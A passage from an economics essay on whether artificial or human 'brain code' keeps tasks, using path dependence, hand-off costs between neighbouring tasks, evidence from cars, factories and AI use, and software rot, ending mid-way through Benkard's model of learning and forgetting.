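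The same applies to invoice checkers. Suppose that each year a firm with a rule-based program has a 10% chance of replacing it with a network, and a firm with a network has a 2% chance of going back. What a firm uses now strongly predicts what it will use next year, because the chance of using a network then is 98% for a firm that already has one and 10% for a firm that has a program. But if one industry starts with programs everywhere and another starts with networks everywhere, the difference between them shrinks. Their shares of firms with networks differ by 53 percentage points after five years and by 8 after twenty, and both shares are approaching 83%.

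Page explains this with a theorem: such a process has only one long-run pattern, wherever it begins, if it has a finite number of states, the chances of moving between them stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other. He thinks that people who write about history neglect this result. Anyone who believes that an early choice mattered permanently has to show which condition fails. The third fails in Arthur's model, where firms past a barrier never return. It would also fail in the two-industry example if both chances of switching were zero, and history would then matter permanently because every firm would keep what it had.

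Hanson's claim about momentum needs only outcome dependence, since the advantage he describes may be temporary. What Page calls a forgetting process fits this well. An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with an extra ball of the same colour, and removes the extra after a fixed number of draws. If extras stay for ten draws and the last ten draws were all maroon, the next ball is maroon with probability 11/12. Over a long enough time each colour still comes up half the time, because the extras are always removed. If they stayed for ever, as in the better-known Pólya process, the early draws would have a lasting influence and the share of maroon balls could settle at almost any value.

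There is momentum if recent investment makes a kind of code more likely to keep its task, given present costs and merits. Hanson's claim about momentum can therefore hold even if some old code eventually lost its task. Proving lock-in also requires showing that no realistic sequence of events would make the code lose the task, and having kept it for thirty years isn't enough to show that.

Page argues that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for equilibrium dependence, though many writers treat them as the sign of path dependence. In one of his urns, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but a brown draw adds far more balls than a maroon draw. Brown takes over in every run, so the early draws affect only how soon. Similarly, a network and a rule-based program could both improve with use, but if the network improved fast enough, it would win whichever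 one firms bought first.

Page thinks this is what happened with cars. Petrol, steam and electric cars all got cheaper as makers produced more of them, but petrol gained the most, and he thinks it would win if history ran a million times. One of his reasons is that nobody can carry electricity in a can. Arthur instead says petrol got its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were briefly better than steam cars and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about as much as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. Page's point about the can is a good argument against electric cars, but it doesn't apply to steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel. The disagreement comes down to how good steam cars would have become with the same investment, which is as hard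 to know as the future cost of an untried network.

Page uses an urn with four colours to show that path dependence doesn't require increasing returns. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown add each other in the same way. Each draw makes that colour less likely next time but makes its pair as a whole more likely, so the long-run shares of the two pairs depend on the early draws. Similarly, a firm that has just bought a rule-based ordering system doesn't need another one, but it may now prefer a rule-based invoice checker.

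He also argues that limits on money, space or time often contribute more to path dependence than increasing returns do. A programmer who spends the year on a rule-based checker can't spend it on a network. If investors had enough money and people to improve every kind of code as fast as possible, the incumbent's revenue would matter much less.

### When the lead only buys time

Arthur's barriers are absorbing partly because payoffs in his model depend only on the number of earlier adopters, not on time, so a technology that nobody in the market chooses never improves. Real challengers often improve anyway, through use on other tasks or in other industries, or through cheaper hardware.

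Adding this to the invoice example changes the result. Suppose rule-based checkers have a lead of 10, well past the barrier, and every firm now chooses them. Each choice adds 1 unit to the rules' value, while networks gain 1.5 units from their use in other industries. The rules' advantage for S firms therefore shrinks by half a unit per choice, and after 14 more choices these firms go back to networks. The R firms follow about five choices later. If networks gained only half a unit per choice from other industries, the rules' advantage would grow with every choice and they would keep the task permanently. The same lead is therefore temporary if the challenger improves faster from its other uses than the incumbent does from the task, and permanent otherwise.

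If the challenger does improve faster, the length of the delay is easy to work out. Suppose the incumbent can do a task for a tenth of the challenger's cost, and the challenger's cost relative to the incumbent's halves every year. After three years the challenger costs 1.25 times as much, and it catches up after about 3.3 years. For a lead of $L$ times and a halving time of $h$ years, the delay is

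$$T = h \log_2 L$$

| Incumbent's cost advantage | Relative cost halves every year | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 20 years | 66 years |

Because of the logarithm, a much bigger lead lasts only a little longer. In the second row, making the incumbent's lead ten times larger doubles the delay, and so does halving the challenger's rate of progress. The rate is therefore more useful than the size of the gap for forecasting when a kind of code will lose a task.

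The delay depends on how fast the challenger's cost falls relative to the incumbent's. If the challenger's cost halves every year while the incumbent's falls by 20% a year, a tenfold lead lasts 4.9 years instead of 3.3. If both halve every year, the lead never shrinks. The loop lengthens the delay by funding the incumbent's improvement. Switching costs also add to it. If firms move only when the challenger runs at half the incumbent's cost, they wait for the ratio of the two costs to halve once more.

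Some supposed cases of lock-in have turned out to be delays. In 1983, Arthur listed FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, among technologies that people had adopted for good reasons and later couldn't escape. Programmers now write most new software in other languages, although Fortran is still common in fields such as weather modelling. A language is a narrower category than a kind of code, since all of these programs are hand-written. But the example shows that lock-in is hard to recognise while it is happening, because a long delay looks the same for the first few decades.

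### Does research follow past research?

The loop depends on people investing in whatever is already ahead. The standard theory of why they might do so comes from *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), which identifies two forces that lead inventors to improve the use of some inputs, such as skilled labour, more than others. The price effect favours inventions for scarce inputs, because the things people make with them are expensive. The market size effect favours inventions for abundant inputs, because more people can use the invention. The strength of each force depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with another.

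For code, suppose that a rule-based checker costs 20% less than a network. In the standard formula, the ratio of the revenue of the rules to that of the network is

$$\left(\frac{p_{rules}}{p_{network}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where $p$ is price and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards the option that has become cheaper. If the two are close rivals, with $\sigma = 5$, the rules take 71% of the revenue, and a programmer who wants to earn money will work on the rules. Now suppose that firms need both, with a network to read each scan and rules to approve the payment, so that $\sigma$ is only 0.5. The cheaper rules then get 47%, and slightly more money goes to the one that has fallen behind. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect momentum where two kinds of code compete for the same job. Where they work together, it may point the other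 way.

Cars provide some of the best evidence of this. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied whether firms that had invented more for one type of car went on to invent more for the same type. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles clean and patents for internal combustion engines dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty ones.

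Their main analysis covers 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. For each one, they added up past clean and dirty patents, reducing each patent's weight by 20% a year. A patent counts for about half after three years and a tenth after ten, so the total mostly reflects recent research, much as Hanson's claim requires. They also measured how many patents of each type other firms had produced in the countries where a firm's inventors worked. They then estimated how each of these measures affected the firm's new patents a year later, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms.

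The figures below show the percentage change in a firm's new patents when the item on the left rises by 1%:

| 1% more of | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own past clean patents | +0.31 | about 0 |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Other firms' past clean patents | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other firms' past dirty patents | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Fuel price | +0.97 | −0.57 |

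Firms that had done more dirty research in the past went on to do somewhat more of both clean and dirty research, perhaps because some of what they had learned was useful for both. But the effect on dirty research was four times as large as the effect on clean research, and that difference creates momentum. Other firms' research had a similar effect, so a firm whose engineers worked in a country where others did a lot of engine research tended to do more of it too.

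By these estimates, a firm with twice as many past dirty patents as an otherwise identical firm will file about 47% more new ones. Because that is less than twice as many, its lead shrinks as the old patents come to count for less. Even if the nearby firms' dirty research also doubled, the increase would be only about 63%. In the terms used for the invoice company, this part of the loop has a strength below 1, so it prolongs a lead without making it permanent.

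That conclusion depends on the method. Aghion and colleagues also tried two other ways of allowing for lasting differences between firms, which gave 0.65 and 1.07 instead of 0.56. A lead would grow at 1.07. They suspect that the method behind this higher figure doesn't fully remove the differences between firms. If so, the figure includes some firms' permanent interest in engines as well as the effect of their past research. Research follows past research under all three methods, but the estimates differ too much to settle whether the effect is strong enough to lock anything in.

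The last row of the table shows the effect of an outside push. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes, and carmakers sell in different places, so some firms faced much larger price rises than others. A 10% higher price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the years up to 2030. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, accumulated clean research caught up with dirty research only well after 2030. With a permanent 40% increase in 2006, it caught up in 2020. Growing incomes also favoured clean research and explain part of the catching up without a price rise, so the simulation doesn't show what would have happened without any outside change.

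They then ran the simulation again with the effects of past research held at their 2005 level. With prices unchanged, clean research lagged by less, but the 40% price rise also helped it much less. Momentum had helped petrol engines keep their lead, and it also helped electric cars once the tax shifted some research towards them. A challenger that gets enough help at the start may therefore need less later.

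A push can come from regulation as well as from prices. Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases reliably led firms towards zero-emission technology. Aghion and colleagues had found no clear effect of emission rules, but they measured limits on exhaust pollutants, which carmakers could meet with better engines.

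Patents cover only the part of the loop in which past research leads to more research. An OECD working paper, *The economic benefits of early green innovation*, provides evidence on the step from research to use. When fuel prices rose, carmakers with earlier patents for electric and hybrid vehicles gained market share, but only seven to eight years after they had built up those patents. For fuel-efficiency patents, the delay was eight to fifteen years. A loop this slow gives an incumbent little protection against a fast challenger. If the challenger's cost relative to the incumbent's halves every year, it falls by a factor of 128 in seven years, more than enough to erase a tenfold lead before the incumbent's new research brings in any extra customers. Software companies can release an improved version within days, so their loop may be much faster, for challengers as well as incumbents.

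## Why neighbouring tasks tend to be done by the same kind of code

An invoice checker has to fit with the tasks around it, because it takes in orders and delivery records and passes approved bills to the person or program that pays them. These connections are the basis for the second half of Hanson's claim, that neighbouring tasks tend to end up with the same kind of code. Arthur's model leaves out such connections, since each firm in it picks one piece of equipment that doesn't have to fit anything else the firm owns.

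Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *A Tangled Task Future* describes work as a network. Two tasks are connected to the extent that people must coordinate them in detail, and a task is tangled when it sits in a densely connected part of the network. A task with few connections of its own can therefore be tangled. For example, signing a weekly report may connect directly to only one other task, but if the report combines the work of twelve interdependent departments, changing it can disrupt them all. Hanson also counts connections to the physical world, so a task that someone does alone can still be tangled.

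In the invoice firm, checking that 40 boxes at $32 come to $1,280 is hardly tangled. Deciding whether to pay a disputed bill from the only supplier of a vital part is very tangled, because it depends on what the purchasing, legal and production staff are doing and affects all of them. Hanson gives no measurements, but he classes tasks such as judging quality, planning, selling and resolving conflicts as more tangled, and tasks such as monitoring, estimating, moving objects and maintaining equipment as less so.

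Firms already group connected tasks into jobs, and jobs into teams, because coordination is easiest when one person does the work. A clerk who finds an order, compares it with the bill and then phones the supplier doesn't have to explain anything to anyone between steps. If a program takes over the comparison, the clerk has to give it the order in a form it can use and then make sense of the result, which adds two hand-offs.

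Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, which people do by starting with the loosest cable at the edge. The least tangled tasks are automated first, partly because they use little of what a brain can do, so a simple program is enough. Automating them also requires fewer changes to neighbouring tasks, and they are the tasks where it matters least that artificial code is less well integrated than a brain. He infers that brains may keep the most tangled tasks for a long time. The connections between tasks don't guarantee this on their own, because they can begin to favour machines once machines do enough of the surrounding tasks.

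### Five tasks in a row

Suppose that handling an invoice takes five tasks in sequence: reading the bill, finding the order, judging whether any discrepancy matters, scheduling the payment and recording it. Staff do each task for $10. Software could do four of them for $6 each, but the judgement would cost $13, mostly because of mistakes. Each hand-off between a person and a program costs $h$ dollars for retyping, explaining or checking. Hand-offs between people or between programs are free.

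An invoice costs $50 to process with staff alone and $37 with software alone. If each hand-off between the two costs $3, switching only the first task to software saves $4 and adds one hand-off, for a net gain of $1. Switching only the second task also saves $4 but adds two hand-offs, for a net loss of $2. Once software does the first task, though, switching the second saves the full $4, because it moves the existing hand-off along the row instead of adding another.

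| Tasks that software does | Cost of the tasks | Cost of hand-offs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| First | $46 | $3 | $49 |
| First two | $42 | $3 | $45 |
| First two and last | $38 | $6 | $44 |
| All but the middle | $34 | $6 | $40 |
| All five | $37 | $0 | $37 |

The change spreads inward from the ends. The firm switches the middle task to software last, even though staff do it for $3 less, because keeping people there would cost $6 in hand-offs.

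If each hand-off costs $5, switching any single task from staff to software doesn't pay. Even switching the first task saves only $4, which is less than the cost of the hand-off it creates. If a different manager runs each task and switches it only when that switch pays for itself, staff will keep all five tasks, although switching them all would save $13. A newly founded firm would use software for all five. This mild lock-in ends as soon as someone can switch two tasks at once. Switching the first two together saves $3, switching the last two saves another $3, and switching the middle task then saves $7.

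The cost of a hand-off determines how large the first change has to be, and also who ends up with the middle task:

| Cost of a hand-off | Smallest first change that pays | Final holder of the middle task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Any one of the four outer tasks | Staff |
| $3 | One end task | Software |
| $5 | Two tasks at one end | Software |
| $10 | All five tasks | Software |

More generally, let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of artificial and brain code on a task, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of neighbouring tasks that each kind does. Artificial code is the cheaper choice for the task when

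$$c_A - c_B < h\,(n_A - n_B)$$

For the middle task with $5 hand-offs, the right-hand side is −10 at first. Software would have to be more than $10 cheaper than staff, so even free software would not be worth installing. Once software does both neighbouring tasks, the right-hand side is +10, and staff can keep the middle task only by being at least $10 cheaper. Hand-off costs therefore delay the switch to software at first and hasten it later. The fact that software ends up doing the middle task doesn't show that it does the task better.

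The example leaves out the one-off switching cost, which gives the incumbent further protection.

### Electric motors on steam-age shafts

American factories faced a similar problem when electricity arrived, because electric motors had to fit into a system built around another power source. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory, in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

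Manufacturers first used large motors to replace the engine and left the rest alone. When an engineering professor visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Like an end task in the row of five, the engine connected to the rest of the factory at one point, so an owner could replace it without moving the looms.

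Larger gains required changing the neighbouring parts too. Factories moved to one motor for each group of machines, and later to one for each machine. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) explain that individual motors let factories build lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the others. An owner with a sound multi-storey building full of shafts could not get most of these benefits just by buying motors. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to such plants, which were still too useful to be worth replacing.

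Motors' share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Old factory layouts were only part of what had held this growth back. Electricity became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917 as regional power companies expanded, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute the faster growth to the combination of these factors.

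Evidence from North Carolina suggests that obstacles outside the factory also delayed electrification. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares the state's manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. It links delays in adoption to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. So some owners may have been waiting for a power line or a loan, and a more convenient building would not have helped them.

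AT&T had a problem closer to Hanson's, because the code already doing the task was brain code. Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of its workforce. Connecting a call looks like a simple, repetitive task, so judging by its content alone, it should have been among the first to be automated. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) trace much of the delay to connections between switching and nearly every other activity in the business, because the business had grown up around the operators.

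### Does automation spread to neighbouring tasks?

Automation might also spread from one task to the next because automating a task tends to make its surroundings more regular. Information comes in standard forms and objects arrive in predictable places, so machines can do the next task more easily. *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson's December 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, compares this spread to settlers clearing land near existing settlements, where they can sell crops and buy supplies. In the row of five, more regular surroundings would lower software's $13 cost on the middle task, in addition to the savings from removing hand-offs. Automation could therefore keep spreading for years after the technology itself had stopped improving.

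Hanson proposed this to explain a surprising result in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), his paper with Keller Scholl. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict these levels from pay, employment, published measures of vulnerability to automation and job features from O*NET, a US database that describes occupations. Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures explained about 15% of the variation, while the 25 most useful job features explained about 55%. The same features predicted automation throughout the period, but the jobs became more suitable for automation, by enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation.

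The best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the job. Hanson takes this as support for his wave, because it picks out people who work closely with a machine. But a job paced by equipment is already partly mechanised, so this feature could as easily be a result of automation as a cause. Scholl and Hanson compared whole jobs and did not track whether a task became automated sooner after its neighbours had. They also found no significant rise in the average reported level of automation, which is some evidence against an advancing wave. Overcoming Bias' *Automation* acknowledges that experts may have raised their standards for calling a job automated, which would hide an increase. According to a May 2025 note in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Scholl says that five more years of data change the results little.

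Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at individual steps instead. In their model, a person who gives a single step to AI has to check the result and try again if it is wrong. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. This saves checking time, but an attempt succeeds only if every step does. If $t_{last}$ is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step, and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ are the chances that AI gets each step right, the expected time for the chain is

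$$\frac{t_{last}}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

They give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three as a chain, the total is only 15.6. AI is therefore assigned the second step, even though that step alone would take a person 6 units and AI almost 12. If a person did the second step, someone would also have to do or check the first, which takes 25 units either way. As in the row of five, the neighbouring tasks are the reason artificial code is assigned a task that a person does better.

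The order of the steps can matter as much as their content. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.

The model assumes that the final check catches every earlier mistake. The worker relies heavily on that check because the three-step chain fails about three times in four, and four units may be too little time to discover that the first step used the wrong data. The result still holds if checking is slower, since the chain stays below the 35.4 units as long as each check takes less than about 9. It is weaker if the check misses mistakes, because the firm then has to deal with them later.

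Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested whether people use AI in this way by combining O*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks with records of which ones people had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. Runs of neighbouring AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, which was longer than when they shuffled the tasks. But an average of 1.45 also means that at least 55% of the runs were a single task.

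They then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. Allowing for differences between groups of occupations, or between types of task, reduced this to between 4 and 6 points. That is still sizeable given that people used AI for only 13% of all O*NET tasks. Tasks two places away made almost no difference after these adjustments.

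They also tested whether AI is used less when the steps suited to it are scattered, given the same share of suitable steps. They found no clear effect in O*NET, but they did find one in 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in order. In those processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. The order of steps is more reliable in these processes than in O*NET, but the data on AI use is worse because they had to borrow it from the most similar O*NET tasks.

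This evidence fits Hanson's claim better than whole-job averages do, but it doesn't establish the cause. Neighbouring tasks are often alike in ways that a database misses, and people may use Claude for both because it is good at both. The records also come from separate conversations with many users, so nobody observed a chain inside a firm. They date from 2025 or earlier, and if AI's limited reliability kept chains short, chains should be longer now.

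### When automation strengthens the remaining human work

Automating some tasks can also help people keep the neighbouring ones. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the whole product, as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker in the model has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

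Suppose a worker divides 60 minutes equally among three tasks. The quality of each task equals the minutes spent on it, and the product's quality is the three multiplied together, so it is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. A machine can do any of the tasks with a quality of 25. Using it for one task gives the worker 30 minutes for each of the others and raises the product's quality to 22,500. Using it for two gives the worker the full hour for the last task and raises the product's quality to 37,500. Using it for all three lowers the product's quality to 15,625, because the machine does the last task with a quality of 25 when the worker could do it with a quality of 60. The best arrangement therefore leaves one task to the worker, even though the machine was better at all three to begin with.

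This effect works in the opposite direction to the hand-off costs in the row of five, where a person left alone in the middle was in a weak position. Which effect is stronger depends on whether extra time makes the person much better at the remaining task. It probably does for someone negotiating with a supplier, but not for someone copying a total from one screen to another. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together even if machines improve smoothly, much as the firm with $5 hand-offs had to switch two tasks at once.

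Software development shows how much the remaining human tasks can matter. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption might have been using AI privately.

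Developers using the full set of tools, including autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions) by only 30%. The gains shrank as the work moved towards stages where people still had to review changes and decide what to publish.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight in a single stage, 2.8 times as much AI output would raise the stage's output by 24%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%, so almost all of any further gain would have to come from more human effort.

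That gives firms a strong reason to automate review as well, which is the inward spread in the row of five. Until they do, the difficulty of replacing reviewers protects them, and they become more valuable as code piles up. But review may not be the only obstacle. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Some of the unreleased software may not have been worth releasing.

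### Do language models make hand-offs cheap?

Much of this reasoning holds only if hand-offs between people and machines are expensive. They usually are with conventional programs, which need exact fields, while people work with emails, scans and conversations. Some firms deal with this through robotic process automation, software that operates other programs by clicking through screens designed for people. The essayist Gwern, commenting on Hanson's wave, calls this absurd and argues that firms have to rethink processes built around human workers. Such software resembles the motor in the Taftville basement, which turned shafts that a factory designed for motors would not have had.

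A language model can read the supplier's email, follow an instruction in plain English and explain its answer to a clerk. If this cuts the cost of a hand-off from $5 to $1, any of the four outer tasks in the row becomes worth automating on its own, so staff lose those tasks sooner. But they keep the middle one, because the best arrangement is now a mixture of staff and software that costs $36, a dollar less than software alone. Cheap hand-offs weaken both of Hanson's effects at the network level, and each task goes to whichever kind of code does it better.

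Easier hand-offs weaken the advantage of giving neighbouring tasks to the same kind of worker only if hand-offs between different kinds improve more than hand-offs within a kind. Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect AI to help people pass work to each other too, for instance by summarising what has been done. If hand-offs between two people became easier by as much as hand-offs between a person and a machine, a clerk would keep the same advantage over a machine on tasks next to those of other clerks.

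Translation is also only part of the work of a hand-off. The receiver has to know whether the result is right, and a fluent explanation doesn't prove that it is. Programmers can read the code that AI writes, and it arrives through the same review system as their colleagues' code, but they have to check it before they merge it. If AI produces more than they can check, the total work of hand-offs can increase even as each one gets easier. The small neighbour effect in the Claude records also comes from a language model, so a shared language had not clearly removed the advantage of keeping neighbouring tasks together.

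Staff at an invoice firm can check a total against the original bill in seconds, but to check whether a model was right to accept a supplier's excuse, they may have to reread the whole correspondence. Language models should therefore make it easiest to mix people and software on tasks where mistakes are quick to spot. Where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, a firm still has reason to give neighbouring tasks to the same kind of code.

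## How the advantage wears away

A firm that keeps its clerks because a machine's work takes too long to check still has to keep their knowledge current as clerks retire, suppliers merge and tax rules change. Each year the firm loses some of what it has invested in any kind of code, and the speed of that loss determines how long an advantage can last after the work that created it ends.

Treat the useful part of past investment as a stock, $K$. Each year the firm adds investment worth $I$, and a share $d$ of the existing stock disappears:

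$$K_{t+1} = (1-d)K_t + I$$

The stock grows until the yearly loss, $dK$, equals the yearly addition, $I$, so it levels off at $I/d$. If the firm loses 20% of the stock a year, it can never hold more than five years' worth of investment, however long it has used the code. If it loses 2% a year, the limit is fifty years' worth.

| | Loses 20% a year | Loses 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which the stock settles | 5 years' worth | 50 years' worth |
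| Share of the settled stock that is under five years old | 67% | 10% |
| Time for half to disappear if investment stops | 3 years | 34 years |
| Challenger's stock after ten years of equal investment, relative to the incumbent's | 89% | 18% |

The first column fits Hanson's claim that what people have done "lately" gives a small, temporary advantage. He sometimes credits brains with a much larger advantage because other systems have long adapted to them, and that requires something closer to the second column. Language and contract law change slowly, while a list of awkward suppliers goes out of date within a few years, so the same clerk can benefit from both kinds of stock.

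Ten times as much past work doesn't make code ten times as good. On a learning curve where costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience, a tenfold increase cuts them by just over half.

### Rot

Old code can also lose its advantage because new work on it achieves less. Suppose a firm pays for 1,000 hours of programming a year. When its invoice checker is new, a useful rule takes five hours to add, so the firm gets 200 rules a year. Ten years later, a rule takes ten hours because the programmer has to check that it doesn't break earlier ones, so the firm gets only 100 for the same money. If a fifth of the rules become obsolete each year, the firm can now sustain only 500 useful rules instead of 1,000.

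Hanson calls this growing difficulty rot. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he explains it by dividing a system into content, which people can change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The division is a matter of degree. An architecture becomes harder to change as it grows and as people fit more content to it. In the invoice checker, a new supplier's payment terms are content, while the assumption that each bill refers to exactly one order is probably architecture. If the largest supplier starts sending a single monthly bill for all its deliveries, a programmer has to find every rule that relies on that assumption, and a ten-year-old program has many such rules.

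Hanson was replying to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whose *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015) pointed to old software that had become more useful with every update. The name of Apache, then the most important web server program, is a pun on "a patched server". Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for one type of personal computer, and it later became the basis of Android phones. By 2015 it had over 20 million lines from more than 14,000 programmers. Lemire credits modularity with keeping such a large program workable. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines. He adds that if old software became inflexible, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server.

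Hanson answered that such systems last because they keep their core architecture, which happens to suit a stable problem. When a new approach or environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again, and he thinks this is why some companies were replacing Oracle's database with newer ones. Lemire had said that programmers, especially young ones, like to start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it, but Hanson thinks people start again far too often for that to be the explanation.

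His answer is hard to test, because anyone can decide whether a system had the right architecture after seeing whether it survived. A proper test would identify the architecture in advance and measure how much work it takes to change. Lemire suggests a different test. If updates damage software, Linux should age faster than programs people rarely touch, and he believes the opposite is true. But programmers choose to work on good projects, as Lemire says, so heavily edited programs could be in better shape than neglected ones even if each edit did a little harm.

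Two years later, in *Do relational databases evolve toward rigidity?* (2017), Lemire conceded part of the point. He discusses research by Vassiliadis and Zarras on open-source databases, which found that tables with many columns tend to survive unchanged for a long time, while narrow ones tend to be removed early. Lemire suspects that so much code depends on the wide tables that changing them takes too much work. This is very close to Hanson's mechanism, although Lemire considers it a defect of one type of database and not a general law. He also notes that firms can limit the problem by having programs request data from each other over the web, so that fewer of them depend directly on the tables.

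Rot matters for momentum mainly because it forces firms to decide again which kind of code to use. Once the old invoice checker needs a complete rewrite, the firm has to pay for a new system either way. It is then in the same position as the newly founded insurer, which needed only 2,500 future claims to justify the challenger, not 25,000. The firm may still choose the old kind of code, since the programmers, tools and connected systems for it are already in place. But the faster a kind of code rots, the more often firms have to make this choice.

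Even when people constantly replace a system's parts, if they do so one at a time, the system around those parts can stay the same, and a challenger never gets to compete to replace the whole. A reader of Lemire's post wondered how much of the original Linux code remained, and suggested that a constantly updated AI would become a ship of Theseus, with every original part eventually replaced.

### Does brain code rot more slowly?

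Hanson thinks the oldest brain code hardly rots. What people learn does slowly rot, making them less mentally flexible with age, but he sees little sign of rot in the evolved systems they learn with. He thinks this is because evolution was short of space. Computer memory is plentiful, so a programmer can open a blank file and write something new but loosely organised. Brains take up room and use a lot of energy, so evolution had to keep finding better ways to organise what was already there. He infers that artificial code should do better where conditions change quickly, since people would have to rewrite the code soon anyway, and worse on stable, long-lasting tasks.

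A programmer who replied to Hanson objected that programmers say code has rotted only when it becomes harder for outsiders to modify, whereas Hanson also used the word for systems that become worse at adapting themselves. A chess program hasn't rotted just because it can't play Go, but it has if developers trying to convert it to Go find rules about particular chess moves scattered through its search procedure. The programmer thought that brain code is about as rotten as code can be by this definition. Hanson agreed that the distinction was possible but kept his broader meaning of reduced adaptability.

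The distinction weakens his comparison. A person can learn accounting with a brain that evolved long before money, but that is a brain adapting itself, whereas the complaint about old software is that other people struggle to edit it. Evolution changes brains so slowly that any difficulties might not show. Rot comes from repeated changes and not from age alone, so a fair comparison would measure how much harder each further change becomes, and nobody has done that for brains. The comparison also has a selection problem much like the one with Linux, because lineages whose brains became too hard to adapt may have died out, leaving only the successes to observe.

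Declining flexibility in older people has explanations besides rot. Lemire points out that ageing physically damages the brain, and that people have less reason to learn a new skill once they can earn a living from an old one. Emulations wouldn't suffer the physical damage, so if that is the main cause, they might stay flexible for much longer than people do. But if Hanson is right about rot, fresh hardware wouldn't help them.

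For a firm today, the learned part matters most, because every clerk it could hire has the evolved part. When an experienced clerk retires, the firm can hire a flexible twenty-year-old who knows none of the exceptions. Replacing the clerk removes any rot in the learned code, but it also loses much of the investment.

### What happens when practice stops

Some of the most detailed evidence on losing skill comes from Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours of labour as the first. After that the hours rose again, whereas on an ordinary learning curve they never rise.

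Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains the rise by letting experience depreciate. If $E_t$ is the company's experience in month $t$ and $q_t$ is the number of planes it finishes that month, his estimate is roughly

$$E_t = 0.96\,E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

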